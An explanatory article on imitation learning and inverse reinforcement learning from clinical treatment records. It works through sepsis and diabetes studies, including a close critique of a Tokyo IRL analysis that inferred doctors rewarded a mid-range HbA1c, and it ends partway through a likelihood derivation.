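# Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning from clinical treatment records

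## Treatment records as demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from examples of someone else's decisions. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopter flight and video games. In medicine the examples come from treatment records in hospital databases, which hold, for each patient, measurements that were available to clinicians and the drugs, doses or procedures they chose. A program can copy those choices directly. It can also work backwards from them to estimate what the clinicians were trying to achieve. This second task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced it in 1998.

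Researchers are interested in treatment records partly because ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for decisions that earn a high score, needs somebody to write the scoring rule. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, a survey of the field, Chadi and Mousannif point out that clinicians with different experience would write different rules, so any single handwritten rule may misrepresent what good treatment is. Thousands of past decisions presumably reflect the priorities of the people who made them. It is harder to know how reliably anyone can recover those priorities, and what happens to patients if a program then pursues them.

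### From a chart to a sequence of decisions

A hypothetical patient with type 2 diabetes visits a clinic every three months. At each visit, her doctor checks her HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past two to three months, and decides which drugs to prescribe. Metformin is the usual first choice. A sulfonylurea lowers blood sugar further by making the pancreas release more insulin, but it can cause hypoglycaemia, which is dangerously low blood sugar.

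| Visit | State | Action |
|---|---|---|
| January | HbA1c 8.2%, no diabetes drugs | Start metformin |
| April | HbA1c 7.3%, taking metformin | Continue metformin |
| July | HbA1c 7.8%, taking metformin | Add a sulfonylurea |

At each decision point, the state is the description of the patient that the model receives, and the action is the doctor's treatment decision. The sequence (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, s₃, a₃) is one demonstration. It does not include the outcome of the July prescription, which would appear only at a fourth visit.

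Somebody has to decide what goes into the state. The table leaves out, for example, her weight, her kidney function and whatever she told the doctor about missed tablets, and some of what clinicians act on never reaches the record at all. The choice of summary can change which treatments the learned rule recommends. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied 19,275 intensive care patients who had sepsis, an infection that damages the organs. The records came from MIMIC, a family of public databases from one Boston hospital. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour blocks with 47 features per patient. They sorted the doses of two treatments, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions per block. To simplify the state, they used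 a standard clustering algorithm to sort the patients' measurements into 100 groups, and then learned a treatment rule. They then repeated the procedure with the same patients and learning algorithm. When they used different random starting points, the new rules agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. When they used 200 groups instead of 100, agreement fell to 14%.

The usual mathematical model for such sequences is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. For the diabetes patient, T would include the probability that metformin lowers an HbA1c of 8.2% to below 7.5% within three months. "Markov" means that the next state is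 assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything in the patient's history that still matters.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each treatment in each state. A reward function scores states or decisions, and good treatment earns a high total score, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Suppose a system's designers award one point for every visit with an HbA1c below 7.5% and subtract five for every episode of severe hypoglycaemia. With γ = 0.9, the three visits above earn 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.9. This is a stated reward, meaning that people wrote it down. Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler one for sepsis, which was zero until the end of the record, then positive if the patient lived and negative if the patient died.

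One more quantity does much of the work in what follows. The long-run value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then choosing as well as possible ever after. It obeys the relation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the average, over possible next states s′, of the highest Q available in s′).

A drug can thus have a poor immediate reward and a high long-run value, or the reverse.

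### Copying the decision or inferring its purpose

Behaviour cloning ignores rewards altogether. It treats every visit as a labelled example, with the state as input and the clinician's action as the correct answer, and it fits a policy with adjustable parameters θ by maximising the log-likelihood of the record:

maximise over θ: Σ log π(a | s; θ), summed over all recorded pairs of state and action.

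If the current model gives the doctor's three decisions probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their logarithms sum to about −1.02. Training adjusts θ to raise this sum across all patients. Weisenthal (2025) notes in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* that this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's policy and the one the hospital's clinicians were following. The method does not require a theory of why they followed it. In the formal analysis in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the expert may follow any policy, good or bad.

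IRL does need such a theory. The standard one, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in 2007, makes an action more probable the higher its long-run value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / [exp(β Q(s, b₁)) + … + exp(β Q(s, bₖ))],

where b₁ to bₖ are all the actions available in state s. The number β expresses how consistently the expert picks the best option; Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who use the same model, call it a rationality coefficient. Near zero it describes someone choosing at random, and as it grows the best action takes nearly all the probability.

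To see how the inference works, suppose that at the July visit the doctor could continue metformin alone, add a sulfonylurea or add insulin. One candidate reward depends mostly on HbA1c and gives these options long-run values of 1, 2 and 0. A second, which penalises hypoglycaemia heavily, gives 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the doctor's choice of a sulfonylurea has probability 0.67 under the first candidate and 0.24 under the second, so this one decision multiplies the odds in favour of the HbA1c reward by about 2.7. Multiplying such factors over every decision in the database and combining them with a prior (how plausible each reward was beforehand) gives a probability for every candidate reward. An inferred reward may be the average of that distribution or the most probable candidate. Many different rewards often fit the same decisions about equally well, as the Tokyo diabetes study illustrates.

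Inferring a reward is useful because the reward can still apply when circumstances change. Ramachandran and Amir call the reward function the most succinct and transferable description of a task. If a new drug arrives, one can compute a new policy from the same reward, whereas a policy cloned from older records has no examples of the drug. Clinicians can also inspect a list of reward weights. Chadi and Mousannif suggest that in medicine it may be wiser to use IRL only to find out what experienced clinicians attend to, rather than to optimise a policy for the inferred reward.

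Inverse reinforcement learning relies on assumptions about doctors. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that stays the same over time. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) disputes the second assumption for clinicians, whose intent changes with the patient's condition, so that they may follow several distinct policies during a single stay. In *Explaining by Imitating*, a study of how to describe diagnostic decisions in Alzheimer's disease, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) object to the requirement that behaviour be optimal for some reward within the class the analyst considers. They add that a reward function explains individual decisions poorly, because it takes a long calculation to get from one to the other. That calculation also needs the transition function, so an analyst who is wrong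 about a drug's effects will compute the wrong Q-values and attribute the difference to the doctor's goals.

### How small copying errors grow

A bad decision by a treatment policy changes the patient, and so changes the next state the policy faces, whereas a spam filter's mistake doesn't change the kind of message it gets next. Clinicians usually cut insulin early when a patient's glucose is falling, so their records contain few patients with very low glucose who are still on a high dose. If a policy cloned from these records misses one such cut, its patient ends up in that state. The policy has hardly any examples of it, so its next decision is more likely to be wrong too.

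Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. Say that the clone disagrees with the experts with probability ε at each step, measured in the states that the experts' own decisions lead to, and that a single step can cost at most 1. A first mistake at step t may spoil that step and every later one, T − t + 1 in all. Adding up over a course of T steps gives at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is a little over half of εT². When the errors concentrate in the early steps the sum can be larger, and the general result, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it, is

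expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the experts + T²ε.

With an error rate of 1%, the extra loss over ten decisions can reach 1, compared with 0.1 if errors only added up. Over twenty decisions, about the longest sequence in the sepsis data, it can reach 4, compared with 0.2. The total can never exceed the number of steps, H, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of H and εH². Matching 99% of clinicians' recorded decisions is therefore weaker evidence of a clone's performance than it appears, because the test scores the clone only in states that clinicians produced.

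Some problems attain this worst-case bound, but it is unclear whether clinical ones come close. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the log-likelihood objective can do better than the older analysis implied. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and one rule serves for every step, the gap between the cloned policy's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to the number of steps, for a given number of demonstrations. If the expert's choices vary at random, they found that growth with the square of the number of steps is unavoidable in the worst case. Clinical records look more like this second case. Hüyük and colleagues note large differences in practice between regions and institutions, and two doctors who see the same recorded numbers will often prescribe differently. The more favourable result also assumes that the expert's policy is among those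 the learner can choose from, which is hard to believe when doctors act on information that the state leaves out.

One remedy from robotics is DAgger, an algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed. The partly trained policy acts, an expert labels the states it reaches with the correct action, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. If the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps, the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. Using DAgger on a ward would start with letting a partly trained model treat patients.

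IRL partly solves the problem of states no clinician ever reached, because a program with a reward and a transition function can calculate what to do in them. But the records contain little evidence about how drugs act in such states or how clinicians would value them. Bajgar and colleagues fit their estimates only where they have data, so they recommend supplementing expert demonstrations with other trajectories.

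### Estimating the effect of an untried policy

Chess programs became strong by playing enormous numbers of games and losing many of them. A lost game harms no one, and the rules are fixed and known. Neither condition holds in medicine, where a policy that tries a large insulin dose to see what happens may cause irreversible brain damage. Even when an experiment is safe enough to run, the result can take years. In Weisenthal's running example of statins, which lower cholesterol, one might have to wait ten years to see whether the patient had a heart attack. Chatbot developers can vary a system's answers and retrain it on users' reactions. Weisenthal argues that the barrier to doing this with treatments is ethical rather than technological, and that it will hold back systems of this kind however capable the models become.

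Developers therefore turn to off-policy evaluation, which estimates how patients would fare under a new policy from records made under another. The basic tool is importance weighting. If π₀ is the clinicians' policy and π the new one, each patient's record receives the weight

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / π₀(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / π₀(a_T | s_T)],

and the estimated value of the new policy is the average of w times the patient's total reward. Records that look like the new policy's work count for more, and the others for less. With enough patients, correct values for π₀, and a state that contains everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, the average comes out right.

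The difficulty is having enough patients. Suppose that at each of ten steps clinicians split evenly between two treatments, while the new policy gives probability 0.9 to one of them. A patient who received the favoured treatment all ten times has a weight of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. One departure reduces the weight to about 40, and ten reduce it to roughly one ten-millionth. Among 1,024 patients, on average one would receive the favoured treatment at all ten steps and ten would receive it at nine, and those eleven people would carry about three quarters of the total weight. If one of them died of an unrelated cause, the evaluation of the policy would change.

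The problem is at least as severe in real data. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy that always picks the same treatment in a given state, so a single mismatch with the record reduces a patient's weight to zero. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had nonzero weight, and their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 in the whole cohort. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment in each state left only 167 patients with nonzero weight. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) gives a similar figure from an earlier sepsis study by Lee and colleagues, in which 2,531 admissions carried as much information as 3.33 equally weighted ones. In the 2026 paper's own check of a policy that treats at random, one patient out of 500 held nearly all the weight.

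A small effective sample is also biased if the patients who keep weight differ from the rest. In the sepsis data, one of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs above every other policy, including the doctors' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment kept any weight, and doctors had withheld treatment from them because they were less ill. This is confounding by indication, in which a drug looks better or worse than it is because of which patients doctors gave it to. It can distort the learned policy as well as the evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died.

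Methods that avoid importance weights can run into the same problem through the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied clot-preventing treatment in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Although each patient had only two decision points, importance weighting left an effective sample of 0.21% of the cohort, about 94 people, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's long-run value by regression. With a reward based on disability at three months and a penalty for early deterioration, the learned policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0101 on a scale little more than one point wide (p = 0.0002). Most of this apparent gain came from how ill the patients were before treatment, since disability at three months depends heavily on the severity of the stroke on arrival. When Rhee predicted both parts of the reward from information available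 before treatment and subtracted the predictions, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Whether copying is enough

Copying clinicians avoids the difficulty of learning from outcomes, but Weisenthal objects that the objective of behaviour cloning contains no term for the patient's benefit. He imagines a medical community that prescribes statins on cholesterol levels alone. A model that copied its doctors perfectly would do the same, and heart attacks among the patients would not change the training objective. If doctors do not know how to treat a disease, a model that imitates them will not learn how to either. The same is true of a language model trained to reproduce the treatment plans in medical notes. Weisenthal sees an added danger there, because the model's command of medical vocabulary makes it look as though it had weighed the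 evidence.

The objection correctly describes the objective of imitation but applies less to its results. Doctors often base their prescriptions on trials, so a copy of their decisions inherits some of that evidence without representing it. Weisenthal grants this, and also concedes that some imitation is important in medicine because departing from standard practice can be problematic. The sepsis findings support this concession. The policy that withheld treatment from the sickest patients was trained using an explicit measure of benefit, survival, and a cloned policy would not have made that particular mistake. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that clinicians actually gave and policies close to theirs, because records cannot be used to evaluate treatments nobody has tried. Their modest hope is that such systems will help clinicians "mimic the best doctors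 at their best moments".

Weisenthal writes the compromise as a single objective:

maximise over π: (expected benefit under π) − λ × (distance between π and the copied policy).

At λ = 0 customary practice has no influence, and at very large λ the result is again a copy of it. No formula gives λ, and Weisenthal thinks clinicians set it implicitly whenever they weigh their own judgement against what colleagues would do. A sensible value would depend on how good prevailing care is and how well the records allow benefit to be measured, and both vary between diseases. The benefit term also has to be specified. IRL would infer it from the demonstrations, but IRL estimates the goal that best explains the doctors' choices under an assumed model of how they choose. That goal matches the patient's good only to the extent that the doctors were pursuing the patient's good and knew how to achieve it.

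## Diabetes records in Tokyo: inferring what doctors were aiming for

*An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment* (Asoh, Shiro and colleagues, 2013) was an early attempt to infer a clinical goal from ordinary outpatient records, using prescriptions from the University of Tokyo Hospital. The group had already modelled diabetes treatment as a Markov decision process. That model needed a reward function, but medical records contain no reward values, so the researchers had written a simple function based on a doctor's opinion. They could not validate that function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) let them infer one from what the hospital's doctors had prescribed instead of relying on one doctor's opinion.

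### The records and the model

The patients had heart disease and attended the hospital regularly. The researchers used records from January 2000 onwards and looked only at diabetes, which generates long treatment histories and contributes to heart disease. Each visit, with its HbA1c result and prescription, counts as one event. Visits were usually about 30 days apart. The researchers cut a sequence wherever the gap between visits exceeded 75 days, and kept only sequences of more than 24 visits, or about two years. This left 801 sequences with 32,198 events, an average of 40 visits each. Patients who came irregularly or stopped coming early are missing, so the inferred goal describes at most the long-term care of people who kept their appointments.

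HbA1c alone defines the state. On an expert's advice, the researchers cut it at 6.0 and 8.0 into three levels, which they called normal, medium and severe. The actions are combinations of seven drug groups:

- biguanides, which include metformin
- sulfonylureas
- alpha-glucosidase inhibitors, which slow the digestion of carbohydrates
- thiazolidinediones, which make the body more sensitive to insulin
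- DPP-4 inhibitors, which prolong the action of gut hormones that stimulate insulin release
- insulin
- rapid-acting insulin

Doctors had used 38 different combinations. The hypothetical patient from the previous section, whose HbA1c went from 8.2% to 7.3% and then 7.8%, would appear in this dataset as severe, then medium, then medium again, so the data would not show the rise that led her doctor to add a sulfonylurea in July.

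To estimate the transition function, the researchers counted how often each HbA1c level had followed each pair of level and prescription. They then applied Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every possible outcome:

T(s′ | s, a) = (number of times s′ followed s and a, plus 1) / (number of times a was given in s, plus 3).

If 1,000 severe patients received a certain combination and 200 were medium at the next visit, the estimated probability of that transition is 201/1,003, or about 0.20. If no severe patient ever received it, the estimate is 1/3 for each of the three levels. Smoothing avoids division by zero and keeps unobserved outcomes from being assigned zero probability. The records contain roughly 275 transitions on average for each of the 3 × 38 = 114 pairs of state and combination, but doctors do not prescribe all combinations equally often.

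### Searching for the reward

Asoh and colleagues assumed that the reward depends only on the patient's HbA1c level, so the reward function consists of three numbers, (R_normal, R_medium, R_severe). Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policy, so they required the three numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They considered values in steps of 0.01, which gives about 5,000 candidate vectors, and treated all of them as equally likely before seeing the data.

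To score a candidate, they used the exponential choice model of Ramachandran and Amir with the rationality coefficient β set to 1, but with an unusual denominator:

P(s, a | R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / [the sum of exp(β Q) over all 114 pairs of state and combination].

The usual denominator covers only the treatments available in the patient's current state, so the only evidence is what the doctor chose there. With this denominator, a reward also becomes more probable if it assigns high values to states that occur often, regardless of what doctors prescribed in them.

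The search used Policy Walk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm, which moves among candidate reward functions and spends more time at the more probable ones.

1. Pick a random reward vector and compute the policy that is optimal for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring vector, for example (0.29, 0.41, 0.30) in place of (0.30, 0.40, 0.30).
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposed reward. If not, update it, starting from the current policy because the new one is usually similar.
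4. Compute the ratio p of the probability of the records under the proposed reward to their probability under the current one. Move if p is at least 1, and otherwise move with probability p.
5. Record the current vector and return to step 2.

The share of samples at each vector approximates that vector's posterior probability. To get a policy rather than a description, one can average the sampled rewards and find the optimal policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir showed that this policy minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward.

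### A reward for staying between 6.0 and 8.0

For the Tokyo records, the sampler converged on the reward values (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) with a probability close to 1, so there was almost nothing to average. Almost all of the inferred reward is for a medium HbA1c level, while normal and severe levels receive the same small reward.

The researchers found this counter-intuitive, since treatment is supposed to bring patients to normal. They checked it by comparing the log-likelihood of the records under three reward vectors, each giving 0.98 to a different state. (The paper prints the smaller entries as 0.1, presumably a misprint for 0.01, because the vectors would not otherwise add up to 1.) The log-likelihood was highest with the reward on medium, at −143,568, compared with −159,878 for normal and −162,928 for severe, so the sampler had found the best of the three.

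The gap between the medium and normal rewards is 16,310 points over 32,198 events, so the medium reward makes an average event about 1.7 times as probable as the normal reward does. Compounded over all the events, this moderate advantage becomes overwhelming. If a researcher had initially considered the normal reward a million times more likely, that would offset only 14 of the 16,310 points. However, this near-certainty depends on the model's assumptions about doctors and drugs. No other set of three numbers comes close under those assumptions, but the result would be just as strong if they were wrong.

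Under the paper's formula, a reward that scored all three states equally would make all 114 pairs equally probable and give a log-likelihood of about −152,500. The reward for normal HbA1c therefore explains the records worse than a reward with no preference. It would be strange if doctors cared so little about the textbook aim of their treatment. The estimate also appears to be at the corner of the grid, since 0.98 is the most that one state can have when the other two get at least 0.01 each. Its exact value is therefore probably due to the grid's limit.

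Asoh and colleagues note that the proportions of normal, medium and severe states in the data were 0.178, 0.65 and 0.172. They suggest that many patients were already at the medium level when they first came, so keeping them there was the doctors' "best-effort target". They also say that the model may be too simple.

### The treatments that follow from it

Having inferred a reward, the researchers computed the policy that maximises it.

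| State | HbA1c | Share of data | Inferred reward | Optimal treatment under that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Below 6.0 | 17.8% | 0.01 | Biguanide and sulfonylurea |
| Medium | 6.0 to 8.0 | 65% | 0.98 | Alpha-glucosidase inhibitor, biguanide, sulfonylurea and thiazolidinedione |
| Severe | Above 8.0 | 17.2% | 0.01 | DPP-4 inhibitor |

Patients with the highest blood sugar get a single, fairly mild drug, while patients at the medium level get four. This reverses the usual practice, which Oh, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal treatment recommendations for diabetes patients using the Markov decision process*, describe as starting with metformin and moving to two and then three drugs when control is inadequate. Their model, built from Korean insurance records, used a reward they specified, based on quality of life minus the cost of medication. It recommended a single drug in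 71% of cases for patients in their first four years of diabetes and in 33% for those with nine years or more. The Korean team also estimated transitions by counting, so the model's closer match to usual practice does not prove that its recommendations are right.

Part of the problem in Tokyo is the inferred reward, which is 0.01 for the normal state and 0.98 for medium. Suppose 20% of normal patients rise to medium by the next visit under treatment A and 50% do under treatment B, while the rest stay normal. Counting only that visit, the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.204 for A and 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.495 for B. The algorithm selects B because more patients rise to medium under it. If the two reward values were swapped, A would have the higher expected reward, 0.786 to 0.495. The inferred reward does not favour keeping a well-controlled patient normal, so a policy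 that optimises it will choose whichever treatment most often precedes a rise.

Oddly, then, the treatment it found for normal patients consists of two drugs that lower blood sugar. Asoh and colleagues do not publish their transition estimates, so any explanation is a reconstruction, but confounding by indication would produce this result. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which can appear to cause heart attacks because doctors tend to prescribe it late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. In the Tokyo data, a patient who has a normal HbA1c while taking a biguanide and a sulfonylurea probably has diabetes that is harder to control than a patient who has a normal HbA1c on no drugs, so her level is more likely to rise back above 6.0 by the next visit. In a transition table that contains only HbA1c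 and drugs, the drugs appear to cause that rise.

A policy built on that table would give both drugs to a patient whose blood sugar is normal without them. Her blood sugar would fall further, and the sulfonylurea could cause hypoglycaemia. Neither the state nor the reward includes hypoglycaemia, so the policy would not be penalised for it. Adding it may be difficult. *Changes in HbA1c and weight, and treatment persistence, over the 18 months*, a study of British patients starting a second diabetes drug, could not assess hypoglycaemia because the database did not record it reliably.

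The four-drug combination for medium patients has a similar explanation. Doctors build up to four drugs when a patient's HbA1c stays above target month after month, so patients on four drugs are likely to be medium again at the next visit, which is what the reward favours. Monthly visits make this worse because, when a doctor adds a fourth drug, the next HbA1c still largely reflects the weeks before the change, and the model records that the patient took four drugs and stayed at the medium level. The reward also does not penalise extra drugs, because it depends only on the patient's state. Ramachandran and Amir had restricted rewards to states because the data usually contain little information about the value of particular actions.

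For severe patients, sparse data may matter more. If insulin brings 20% of them down to medium by the next visit, a combination that no severe patient ever received looks better, because smoothing gives it a probability of 1/3. Three patients, two of whom improved, would raise the estimate to 3/6. An algorithm that searches 38 combinations for the highest value tends to pick ones whose estimates are too high by chance. This is likely to affect DPP-4 inhibitors, the newest of the seven groups, which went on sale in Japan only in December 2009. Confounding could also inflate their estimates, since a doctor who gives a severe patient only a DPP-4 inhibitor may have reason to expect an easy recovery. In the medium state, smoothing puts rare combinations at a disadvantage, because most patients there probably stay medium and 1/3 is low by comparison. Even so, twenty visits by a couple of stable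 patients would yield an estimate of 21/23, or 0.91.

### Whether a better reward would have been enough

The same group had a similar problem even when they rewarded normal test results. Shiro, Kamishima and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis for Clinical Data of Cardiac Disease using Reinforcement Learning*, studied heart failure treatment at the same hospital. They gave one point when the test results were normal and zero otherwise, and estimated the long-run value of each drug combination directly from the records. One of the tests was BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. Prescribing nothing had the highest estimated value at every level of BNP. For patients with severely raised BNP, its value was 1.508, compared with 0.960 for the next best option, the diuretic furosemide.

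Shiro and colleagues found this hard to interpret. They suggested doctors may prescribe according to some underlying condition that the test values do not show, in which case untreated patients do well because they were healthier to begin with. They also thought the learning algorithm might not have converged, or that some patients' BNP might be naturally high. If they are right about the underlying condition, correcting the Tokyo diabetes reward by hand would not have made the resulting policy safe, because the estimates of each drug's effects would still be wrong.

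*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists ways to reduce this bias: comparing patients who start different active drugs, measuring disease severity, and using propensity scores, which adjust for each patient's probability of getting the treatment. These methods need information about why doctors chose as they did. The Dutch study *Do Treatment Quality Indicators Predict Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Diabetes?* adjusted for age, duration of diabetes, earlier treatment and several other characteristics, whereas the Tokyo model had one variable with three levels. Even clinical records may omit the reason for a prescription or leave it in free text that researchers cannot use, according to the reporting guideline *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*.

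Adjustment can also reduce the usable data. In *Markov Decision Process–Based Personalized Follow-Up Planning for Type 2 Diabetes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues recently modeled follow-up visits for 41,398 diabetes patients in Nanjing. They chose not to match or weight the patient groups, partly because doing so could have left too few observations for some transitions. They describe the model's predicted benefits as projections rather than causal effects.

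### How well the reward explained the doctors

Asoh and colleagues compared the optimal policy with their estimate of the doctors' policy and reported, without giving a figure, that the similarity was "unfortunately not so high". Some mismatch was inevitable because the optimal policy contains only three prescriptions, one per HbA1c level, while the doctors had used 38. But even the best of the candidate rewards did not explain the doctors' decisions well, since the doctors mostly did not choose the treatments that were optimal under it.

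The authors took the mismatch as a sign that a reward based only on the patient's current state may be too simple. They called their results preliminary and noted that nobody had checked whether the Markov assumption holds for these records. Their model treats all doctors and all patients as alike, so they proposed a hierarchical version in which individuals can differ. They also wanted to add hidden variables for the parts of a patient's condition that HbA1c does not show, and to let decisions depend on longer histories of tests and treatments. They did not list among the limits their assumption that the recorded decisions were good ones, which a later study of diabetes records relaxed.

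Most of these extensions require more states, and Policy Walk slows down as states are added because it has to keep re-solving for the optimal policy. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a sampler whose steps need much less computation. It scales better than Policy Walk and also handles continuous measurements, so HbA1c would no longer have to be divided into three levels. The shortage of observations is harder to fix. When Shiro and colleagues tried to define the heart failure states by three or more tests at once, each state had so few records that they left those results out.

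## Why the Tokyo model concluded that doctors prefer a raised HbA1c

A reward for keeping HbA1c between 6.0 and 8.0 fitted the Tokyo records far better than a reward for normal HbA1c. The doctors may have been aiming for that range. Or that range may have been the best that most of their patients could manage, which is how Asoh and colleagues read the result. It is also possible that the formula used to score the candidate rewards gave the middle range a higher score regardless of what the doctors prescribed.

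### Targets of the period

Until April 2012, Japanese clinics reported HbA1c on a scale set by the Japan Diabetes Society (JDS). Its values run about 0.4 percentage points below those on the NGSP scale, which most other countries use. *International clinical harmonization of glycated hemoglobin in Japan* (Kashiwagi, Kasuga and colleagues, 2012) gives the official conversion as NGSP = 1.02 × JDS + 0.25.

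The Tokyo paper does not state which HbA1c scale it used, but the older JDS scale is more likely. The paper appeared in English in 2013, and the society had wanted original papers in English to use international values since July 2010, according to *HbA1cの国際標準化に伴う表記法の変更*, a notice from the medical publisher Nankodo. But Shiro and colleagues' heart failure study used the same hospital's records up to October 2010, and the diabetes study probably drew on the same extract. The upper cut-off of 8.0 is also where the society's "poor" grade began on the JDS scale. The medium band therefore probably corresponds to about 6.4 to 8.4 in the units used elsewhere.

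| Society's grade of control | JDS scale | NGSP scale | Level in the Tokyo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 5.8 | Below 6.2 | Normal |
| Good | 5.8 to 6.4 | 6.2 to 6.8 | Normal below 6.0, otherwise medium |
| Inadequate | 6.5 to 6.9 | 6.9 to 7.3 | Medium |
| Not good | 7.0 to 7.9 | 7.4 to 8.3 | Medium |
| Poor | 8.0 and above | 8.4 and above | Severe |

A doctor who lowered a patient's HbA1c from 7.8% to 6.3% improved her control by two grades, but both values fall in the model's medium band, so the model recorded no change. *Hba1c, Blood Pressure, and Lipid Control in People with Diabetes* gives a later target of below 7.0% for both Japan and the United States. This is about 6.6% on the JDS scale, which is also in the medium band, so doctors could follow the guidance and still have mostly patients in that band. But the society graded lower values as better, with no lower limit,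 whereas the inferred reward is 98 times as high for medium as for normal.

There is a medical case against very low HbA1c targets for patients like these, who all had heart disease. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the results of ACCORD, a trial of 10,251 patients who had cardiovascular disease or additional risk factors for it. Half were treated intensively, with a target below 6.0%, and reached a median of 6.4% after a year. The standard group aimed for 7.0 to 7.9% and reached a median of 7.5%. The investigators ended the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). Hypoglycaemia that required assistance was also more common with intensive treatment. On the JDS scale,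 the standard group's target is about 6.6 to 7.5%, well inside the Tokyo model's medium band, and the intensive group's median is about 6.0%, on the border between medium and normal.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the extra deaths. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a recent review, connects them with hypoglycaemia, but NEJM Journal Watch reported that few deaths in the trial were attributable to it. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a reanalysis that adjusted for patients who switched treatment, concludes instead that the intensive target reduced mortality. The trial was published in June 2008. If the diabetes records also end in October 2010, more than three quarters of the period they cover had passed by then, so the trial can't have influenced most of the Tokyo prescriptions. Japanese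 guidance later adopted a lower limit on HbA1c for some patients. *Individualized treatment of diabetes mellitus in older adults* gives a range of 7.0% to below 8.0% for people aged 75 or over who take drugs that can cause severe hypoglycaemia and are in two of three health categories.

Doctors who prefer the middle band would be expected to reduce treatment when a patient falls below it. ACCORD's protocol required this in the standard group, where doctors intensified treatment at 8% or above and reduced it if HbA1c stayed below 7%. Asoh and colleagues do not report how often the Tokyo doctors reduced treatment for patients below 6.0, so a real preference for the middle band is possible but has no direct support.

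### What patients could achieve

The authors interpret 6.0 to 8.0 as the doctors' "best-effort target", which is medically plausible but hard to reconcile with the method. In IRL, the transition function describes what the drugs can achieve, and the reward describes what the doctor wants. Doctors who want a normal HbA1c but seldom achieve it will still choose the drugs that offer the best chance of it. If the transition function is right, their choices reveal that goal even when most patients never reach it.

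The model's conclusion is easier to explain if its transition function is wrong about individual patients. Suppose a strong drug combination brings 20% of patients with a medium HbA1c to normal on average, but would cause hypoglycaemia in one frail patient without that benefit. Her doctor therefore doesn't prescribe it. The model uses the same transition table for every patient, so this decision counts as evidence that the doctor places little value on a normal HbA1c.

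### A likelihood driven by how often states occur

The Tokyo formula divides by a sum over all 114 pairs of state and treatment, so it treats a prescription for a medium patient as if the doctor had chosen it over prescriptions for normal and severe patients. But the doctor was choosing only a drug and could not choose the patient's HbA1c.

The consequence is easiest to see with future rewards left out, so that Q(s, a) is just the reward for the patient's current level. All 38 treatments then have the same value in a given state, and the log-likelihood of the records becomes

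N × [p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + p₃R₃ − log(38 × (exp R₁ + exp R₂ + exp R₃))],

where N is the 32,198 events, p₁ to p₃ are the shares of events at the three HbA1c levels, and R₁ to R₃ are the rewards for those levels. The prescriptions have dropped out entirely. With the reward on medium, the average reward per event is 0.65 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.01 = 0.6405, and the logarithm is 5.182. The difference, −4.541, multiplied by 32,198 gives about −146,200.

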